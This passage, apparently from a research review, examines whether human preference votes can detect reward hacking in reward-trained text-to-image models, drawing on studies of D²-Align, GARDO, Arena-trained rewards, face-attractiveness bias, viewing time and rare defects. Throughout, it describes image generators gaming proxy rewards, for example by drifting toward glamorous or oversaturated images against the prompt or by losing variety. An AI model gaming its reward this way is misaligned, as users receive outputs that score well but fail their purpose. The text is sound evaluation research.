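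The first study used 100 random prompts and 20 raters. For each prompt, all five models used the same seed, and raters saw the images in random order without model names. They picked the best image on several criteria. D²-Align got 48.2% of the overall votes, 61.7% for detail, 52.2% for match to the prompt and 29.0% for colour. If the five models were equally good, each would get 20%.

This is strong evidence that people liked D²-Align's images, but weaker evidence that the method causes less reward hacking for the same gain in reward. With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, the starting model scored 0.310, D²-Align 0.343, DanceGRPO 0.361 and Flow-GRPO 0.367. D²-Align therefore raised the score less than DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO did. Earlier checkpoints of those two methods, with scores near 0.343, would have made a fairer comparison. SRPO scored 0.296, below the starting model, so its images can't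 show the effect of a rising HPSv2.1 score.

The overall question also listed detail, colour and match to the prompt as things to consider, which may have drawn raters' attention away from other faults, such as a face that looks wrong.

In the second study, 20 people judged variety using 80 sets of images. The sets tested faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones, with 20 sets for each. The prompts explicitly requested variation, such as different painting styles or lighting. Raters chose the model whose images best reflected the requested variety and avoided repetition.

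This study let voters choose the untrained FLUX.1-dev, so it can test whether reward training reduced variety, unlike the studies by Jena and colleagues and by Sorokin and colleagues. For photographic tone, the untrained model got 26.7% of votes, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Vote splitting between the two reward-trained models can't easily explain the gap, since together they got only 18.0%.

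The evidence on artistic style is less clear. The untrained model got 18.2% of the votes and Flow-GRPO got 8.6%. The published figures imply that DanceGRPO got about 13%, so the two reward-trained models together got slightly more votes than the untrained one. If the two reward-trained models produced similar images, vote splitting could explain why the untrained model beat each of them.

The small number of sets also makes these results uncertain. If all 20 people judged all 20 sets for each quality, and votes on the same set had a correlation of 0.3, the untrained model's lead over Flow-GRPO would be 19 ± 14 points for tone and 10 ± 13 points for style. The evidence for a loss of variety is therefore stronger for tone than for style.

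D²-Align got the most votes for all four kinds of variety, including 33.7% for tone and 37.3% for style. Reward training evidently doesn't have to reduce variety. It is less certain that D²-Align increased variety compared with the untrained model, because the number of sets was small. This is especially true for tone, where its lead was only seven percentage points.

### When there are scores but no votes

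The GARDO paper (He et al.) reports no human study of its method and relies on automatic scores and example images. GARDO is meant to detect reward hacking during training by looking for images that the proxy reward ranks much higher than two other scorers do. It applies the KL penalty only to the most suspicious images, initially about 10%, and gives more weight to good images that differ from others made for the same prompt.

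The two other scorers are ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. He and colleagues also include these in their final evaluation as unseen measures. The model doesn't train directly to raise either score, but both affect which images receive a penalty, so they are not held-out scorers in the strict sense. The diversity measure has a similar problem, because training and evaluation both use the image network DINOv3 to judge how much images differ. Three quality scores remain that training did not use:

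| Score | Starting model | GARDO, 600 steps on text recognition | GARDO, 2,000 steps on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.40 | 22.41 | 22.34 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.4 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 9.75 | 9.27 |

Text-recognition training raised the proxy reward from 0.58 to 0.92 without lowering any of these scores, which is encouraging. GenEval training raised the proxy reward from 0.63 to 0.95, but HPSv3 fell. Without GARDO, the same amount of training reduced HPSv3 to 6.73, so GARDO probably prevented most of the drop. Human votes are needed to determine whether GARDO's images are better or slightly worse than the starting model's.

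Such a study would need image sets as well as single images. When He and colleagues combined GARDO with another training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, the HPSv3 score rose to 12.17 while diversity fell from 21.84 to 14.57.

### Comparing votes and rewards prompt by prompt

Average scores can hide images that training over-optimized for the proxy reward. To find them, the experimenter can calculate how much the reward rose from the baseline's image to the trained model's image in each pair, then group the pairs by the size of that rise. If the reward tracks what people want, the trained model should win more often in the groups with larger rises.

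Consider a study with 200 prompts, one pair per prompt and five forced-choice votes on each pair:

| Rise in proxy reward | Pairs | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 50 | 56% |
| Second quarter | 50 | 58% |
| Third quarter | 50 | 54% |
| Largest quarter | 50 | 36% |

People clearly dislike the images with the largest reward gains, even though the overall win rate of 51% suggests that training made little difference. The win rate is 20 points lower in the quarter with the largest gains than in the other three, give or take 11 points with a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same pair. Reward hacking would produce this pattern if it affected only some of the images.

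An unusually bad baseline image can also produce a large rise in reward, but it would tend to raise the trained model's win rate, so it can't easily explain a low one. A more likely alternative is that the quarter of pairs with the largest rises contains a different kind of prompt, such as long texts, on which the trained model does badly for some other reason. Comparing pairs within each type of prompt helps to rule this out.

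The same method can help explain why a held-out score falls. In the study by Li and colleagues, the 160 natural prompts could be divided by whether the trained model's image or the starting model's had the higher HPSv2.1 score. If people still chose the trained model's image on prompts where the starting model's scored higher, their preferences would conflict with the scores for the same pictures. If they chose the starting model's image on those prompts, the lower scores would reflect real losses that larger gains on other prompts had outweighed.

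The pairs with the largest reward gains and the lowest win rates are a good place to start looking for faults. Anything found this way needs new votes to confirm it, unless the registered plan includes the analysis.

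## What preference votes cannot show

Comparing votes with rewards pair by pair reveals a fault only when the two disagree about it. If voters make the same mistake as the proxy reward, votes and rewards rise together, and the result looks like a genuine improvement.

### Biases that voters and rewards share

A scorer trained on votes learns to reward the features that tend to win votes, whether or not they make an image better for its purpose. A generator trained with that scorer produces more of those features, and new voters who judge the same way then favor its images.

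A vote for an image of a face can reflect the face's attractiveness rather than the image's quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated. Half were real photographs, which let the researchers compare how people ranked two photographs of similar technical quality. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to rank by fidelity and quality. In a simulated leaderboard built from these rankings, attractive generated faces finished about 124 Elo points above less attractive real ones, which corresponds to winning 67% of votes between the two. However, people rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so liking an image may have raised its attractiveness rating.

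The scorers show the same bias. Mannering and colleagues used software to edit 100 faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS, another vote-trained scorer.

They then gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. Predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, so the images scored higher while showing the opposite of the prompt. Nobody voted on these images, but the ranking study suggests that many people would have liked them.

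Asking people to rank by fidelity rather than "aesthetic preference" reduced the bias a little (p = 0.028) but didn't eliminate it. A more direct check is to include prompts for which the suspected bias gives the wrong answer, such as requests for a plain face, a foggy street or a rough pencil sketch. If the trained model makes these prettier than requested, raters who judge how well the image matches the prompt have a clear reason to vote against it.

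Scorers also have biases that voters don't share. According to *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid and detailed images, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim, muted and simple ones. Both scorers were trained on human votes, but their biases are opposite, so they can't both reflect general human tastes. New votes are good at revealing when a reward gain comes from one scorer's bias. They are less likely to reveal when it comes from a taste the scorer learned correctly, because voters share that taste.

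### A reward trained on Arena votes

Ban and colleagues' study tests this problem on a large scale, because votes on Arena supplied both the reward and the final evaluation. The researchers are affiliated with Arena's operator, and they trained their scorer on about five million votes cast from April 2025 to June 2026.

They also added a separate penalty for reward hacking. Detectors looked for two known faults, garbled lettering and a drift toward photographs, on prompts where these would be unwelcome. If z is the vote-trained score after standardising, the model received:

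z − v × max(z, 0)

Here v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty image therefore loses any positive score, but a clean image gets no bonus, so the model can't earn reward just by avoiding detected faults.

Blind votes by Arena's users gave these ratings:

| Model | Arena rating |
|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, before training | 1,132.8 ± 14 |
| FLUX.2-dev, trained without the penalty | 1,190.3 |
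| FLUX.2-dev, final version | 1,202.1 ± 13 |
| Ideogram 4, before training | 1,204 ± 4 |
| Ideogram 4, trained without the penalty | 1,224 ± 13 |

If the margins are 95% intervals, the full gain for FLUX.2-dev is between about 50 and 88 points, which is solid evidence that Arena's voters preferred the trained model. The evidence that the penalty helped is much weaker. The final version averages the weights of two models, one trained with the penalty and one without. It leads the model trained without the penalty by 12 points, which is within the margin of error. The model trained with the penalty was not rated separately on Arena, and an AI judge rated it about the same as the model trained without the penalty.

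The votes in the final evaluation were new, since the trained models didn't exist when the training votes came in. But they came from the same website, used the same voting method, and probably came from many of the same people. Ban and colleagues report no separate panel of raters. Their result shows that the scorer predicted what Arena's voters would like, but not whether people judging in another way would agree.

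The most revealing Arena comparison would have included the model trained only with the scorer that learned from votes. In an AI judge's assessments, this model's images held up on aesthetics but fell further and further behind the starting model's on matching the prompt. If Arena's voters had preferred them anyway, that would have been strong evidence that the voters and the scorer shared a bias. Arena's voters saw only images from the combined recipes, so it is unknown which they would have preferred.

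An independent panel is the obvious remedy. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), an earlier study from the same group, collected votes on purpose-built web pages instead of on Arena. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore and a checklist of the prompt's contents won 55.9% of 760 votes against its starting model. But the researchers collected 496 of those votes after the first 264 came out close to even, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence.

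Other voting sites can also serve as a check. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes one run by Alibaba, where over 200 evaluators from a range of professions judge specific qualities, such as subject accuracy. A gain that appears on two such sites is less likely to depend on the habits of one group of voters. It could still depend on a bias that nearly everyone has, such as a preference for attractive faces.

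### What a quick look misses

A voter who glances at two images can easily compare their colour and contrast, but needs longer to notice that a chair has no back legs. Kao and colleagues list brightness, contrast and saturation among the features that a trained model may exploit while ignoring the prompt.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which over 50,000 people tried to distinguish 450 generated images from 149 real photographs. In part of the experiment, the website randomly chose how long each image stayed on the screen.

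| Viewing time | Generated images correctly identified |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 82% |

Extra viewing time helped most with functional flaws, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. Accuracy on images with these flaws improved by 18% when viewing time went from one second to unlimited, compared with 11% for images with anatomical or stylistic flaws.

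People in the experiment were looking for signs of AI, so they may have examined the images more carefully than people choosing a favourite would. The experiment also used images that didn't look fake at first glance, which probably made viewing time matter more. Still, people who vote after three seconds can't take into account a flaw that takes ten seconds to find.

De Ridder (1995), in *Naturalness and Image Quality*, varied the colourfulness of natural images and asked people to judge both quality and naturalness. They preferred images that were more colourful but looked somewhat unnatural. This is consistent with the oversaturated images that some reward-trained models produce, but it doesn't show that this general taste for colour is stronger when people look only briefly.

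*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had ten professional designers, who might be expected to look past surface appeal, compare AI-generated posters, logos and similar work. The designers first read the prompt on a separate screen, could zoom in, and were advised to spend about two minutes on each evaluation. None of nine automatic scorers, including PickScore and HPSv2.1, agreed with the designers' majority more than 55% of the time, while a single designer would agree with it about 74% of the time. Either designers want different things from the voters whose choices trained these scorers, or the scorers work poorly on graphic design. The study had no group of ordinary users, so it can't separate the two explanations.

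*Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared artists and laypeople, who generated images and picked one of four variants each time. It found no difference in how well the two groups chose (p = 0.71). But it defined the best variant by CLIP similarity, an automatic measure that could easily fail to capture what an artist sees.

There is little direct evidence that brief viewing changes preference votes. In the study of faces, people who spent longer on the survey were somewhat less biased toward attractive faces, but the link wasn't statistically significant. None of these experiments varied viewing time while people chose between images from a reward-trained model and its starting model.

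That experiment would be cheap to run. The experimenter could randomly assign raters to view the images for three seconds or for at least 20 seconds with zoom. If the trained model's true win rate were 55% in the first group and 45% in the second, about 390 independent decisive votes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Rare failures

A study can also miss a fault simply because it never comes up. Suppose raters inspect one image for each of 160 independent prompts and find no severe defect. If the true defect rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^160. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

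p = 1 − 0.05^(1/160) = 1.9%

If a study generates one image per prompt and finds no defects, the highest defect rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean images, and ruling out 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. At a defect rate of 1.9%, a service that made a million images a day would produce about 19,000 defective ones.

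The 1.9% limit holds only if raters notice every defect. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 3.7%. Each image must also come from an independent prompt. If the 160 images came from 20 prompts with eight images each, and a defect affected either all or none of a prompt's images, the study would have only 20 independent observations and the limit would be 14%.

Win rates are far worse at finding rare defects than direct inspection is. Suppose the trained model ruins 1% of its images and loses every comparison that includes one, but is otherwise as good as the baseline. Its win rate would then be 49.5%. Detecting that half-point drop from 50% with 80% power would take about 78,500 independent decisive votes, whereas inspecting 299 images gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one ruined image.

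A better way to find rare faults is to generate many images, use automatic detectors to pick out suspicious ones, and have people inspect those. Prompts involving hands, crowds or small lettering deserve extra attention. People should also inspect a random sample of the images that the detectors passed. Inspecting the baseline's images in the same way shows whether training introduced the fault.

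### Many slight wins and a few bad losses

A fault that appears in the study may still hardly affect the result, because each comparison counts once however much worse the losing image is. Suppose the trained model's image is slightly sharper than the baseline's for 90 prompts out of 100 and unusable for the other 10. If everyone notices the sharpness, the trained model wins 90% of votes, but anyone who needs a usable image every time would be better off with the baseline.

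The strength gap in a Bradley-Terry model has the same limitation. It reflects how consistently people choose one side, so a tiny difference that everyone notices gives a larger gap than a serious fault in a minority of images.

Ban and colleagues' results show that a model can have a good win rate and still lose on many prompts. Their AI judge compared FLUX.2-dev before and after training without the penalty on 1,000 prompts. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counted as half a win if its two verdicts differed. The trained model's win rate was 64.2%, but it lost in both orders on 204 prompts. These figures imply that it won in both orders on about 487 prompts and that the verdicts differed on about 309.

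The model trained with the penalty had a similar win rate, 63.5%, and clearly lost on 234 prompts. Only 92 of those were also clear losses for the first model, so the two models failed on largely different prompts. The win rates don't show which model's failures were worse.

The most direct remedy is to ask raters to mark severity. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, designers marked each image as having no, minor or major "hallucinations", meaning content that departed from the prompt. They gave about 10% of images a major flag, but they disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.14 for one group and 0.17 for the other, and individual designers gave major flags to between 3% and 26% of images.

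Because raters vary so much in strictness, each should judge images from both models, so that a harsh rater penalises both. The scale also needs to match the question. Zhu and colleagues reserved the major flag for content unrelated to the prompt, so a badly distorted hand might not receive it. For reward hacking, levels based on how usable the image is would work better, such as "fine as it is", "needs a small fix" and "unusable".

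### Other prompts, users and training runs

A well-run study supports a claim about the prompts and people it sampled. Ban and colleagues repeated their AI-judged comparison on 791 prompts from a public benchmark, using the same checkpoints. The win rate fell from 64.2% to 56.3% for FLUX.2-dev trained without the penalty, and from 66.0% to 60.1% for the final version. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's simpler prompts left less room for improvement. Selection bias could also explain part of the fall, because they had chosen the checkpoints using the first set of prompts.

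The choice of judge mattered about as much. On the original prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the final version 66.0%, while GPT-5.4 gave it 57.2%. Groups of people can differ in the same way, so a claim about designers, children or users in another country needs votes from those people.

A result for one starting model also does not show how the same reward will affect another. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, training with the HPSv2 reward made BrushNet's images excessively bright and cluttered. The same reward gave pleasing results with FLUX.1 Fill, whose images were rather plain before training.

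Further training can also undo a good result, so votes on images from step 500 are weak evidence about images from step 1,000. For instance, variety may keep shrinking, as Liu, Li and colleagues found in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026).

Han and colleagues make a more theoretical argument that votes may miss damage already under way. They call the set of images that the starting model produces its manifold, and say that training causes manifold drift when the trained model starts producing images outside that set. In principle this shouldn't happen. Many training methods aim to raise the reward while staying close to the starting model, and the ideal solution to that problem is:

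trained probability of an image ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets how strongly the method discourages change. If the starting model would never produce an image, ideal training leaves that image's probability at zero, however high its reward. Ideal training therefore only makes the model produce some of its existing images more often. Practical methods adjust the steps that turn noise into an image, which does not guarantee that the trained model will produce only images the starting model could.

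A toy experiment shows how misleading the reward can be. The researchers trained a small model to generate points on a curved surface, then used FlowDPO to steer it toward two preferred regions. With the weakest constraint on drifting from the starting model, 92% of the points landed in the preferred regions, but none were on the surface. The researchers' own method put 92.7% in the preferred regions and kept 92.2% of all points on the surface.

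Han and colleagues argue that, for real images, the type of reward determines whether people notice the drift. With a text-recognition reward, the rest of the picture can visibly degrade. A reward for the quality of the whole image, such as PickScore, keeps the picture looking good, so people won't suspect drift, even though it may be helping to raise the score.

The study doesn't test this warning, though it is plausible. Its image experiments all trained on text accuracy, and its toy experiment had no human judges. Han and colleagues also accept that leaving the manifold can help when the starting model is weak, since a better model has to produce images that the old one couldn't. If people examine an image carefully and find nothing wrong, drift alone is a poor reason to call it worse. Any harm should show up elsewhere, such as on unusual prompts or after more training, and votes on those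 images would be a fair test of the theory.

### Whether preference is the aim

All of these limits apply only if a vote can be wrong, which some people would dispute. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* uses human judgement as the standard in its definition of reward hacking. On a strict reading of that definition, an image that people prefer can't be an example of reward hacking.

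There is a good case for judging images by viewers' preferences. Most pictures are made to please somebody, and it is hard to see who has the authority to overrule the people looking at them. It is not clear that experts have that authority. Zhu and colleagues found that designers agreed with one another about as much as people do when ranking sushi or films, and less than people do about the quality of photo-style images.

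Some votes that look like mistakes may also be reasonable. *Influence of chroma variations on naturalness and image quality of stereoscopic images* describes a theory by Janssen and Blommaert in which image quality depends on usefulness as well as naturalness. They call an image useful if the viewer can easily tell things apart in it, and stronger colour makes that easier. A voter may therefore pick a slightly unnatural picture because it is clearer.

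One person can have several preferences about the same image. Someone may like a picture at first glance, then reject it after noticing that a person in it has three arms. Someone who asked for an unattractive face may admire a glamorous one but have no use for it. Collins and colleagues used ratings from people who judged how satisfied they would be with an image as a phone background, a T-shirt design or part of a slide presentation. A user might want a photorealistic owl for the slides and a less realistic one for the T-shirt. The researchers averaged the ratings into one score, and a general question about preference combines the purposes in much the same way.

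The gap between appeal and usefulness is wider in professional work. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six image generators 403 briefs based on award-winning designs. All six scored below the original works on originality, although their images generally looked finished and appealing. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an AI judge gave the scores and the project belongs to the makers of ArtArk, the only generator that beat the award winners overall.

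Considered judgement can be the same voters' preference after they have looked carefully and know what the image is for. If they would then reverse their quick votes, the trained model has exploited the way they voted, and it seems fair to call that reward hacking. If they would still choose a vivid, glamorous picture, and it does what they wanted, calling the result reward hacking replaces their taste with someone else's.

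Viewers can't tell by looking whether some images serve their purpose. People may prefer a diagram of a heart with the valves in the wrong place, however long they study it, because they don't know where the valves go. Even a considered vote is the wrong measure for such an image. A doctor can check the anatomy, and a short quiz can show whether students learned the right thing from the diagram.
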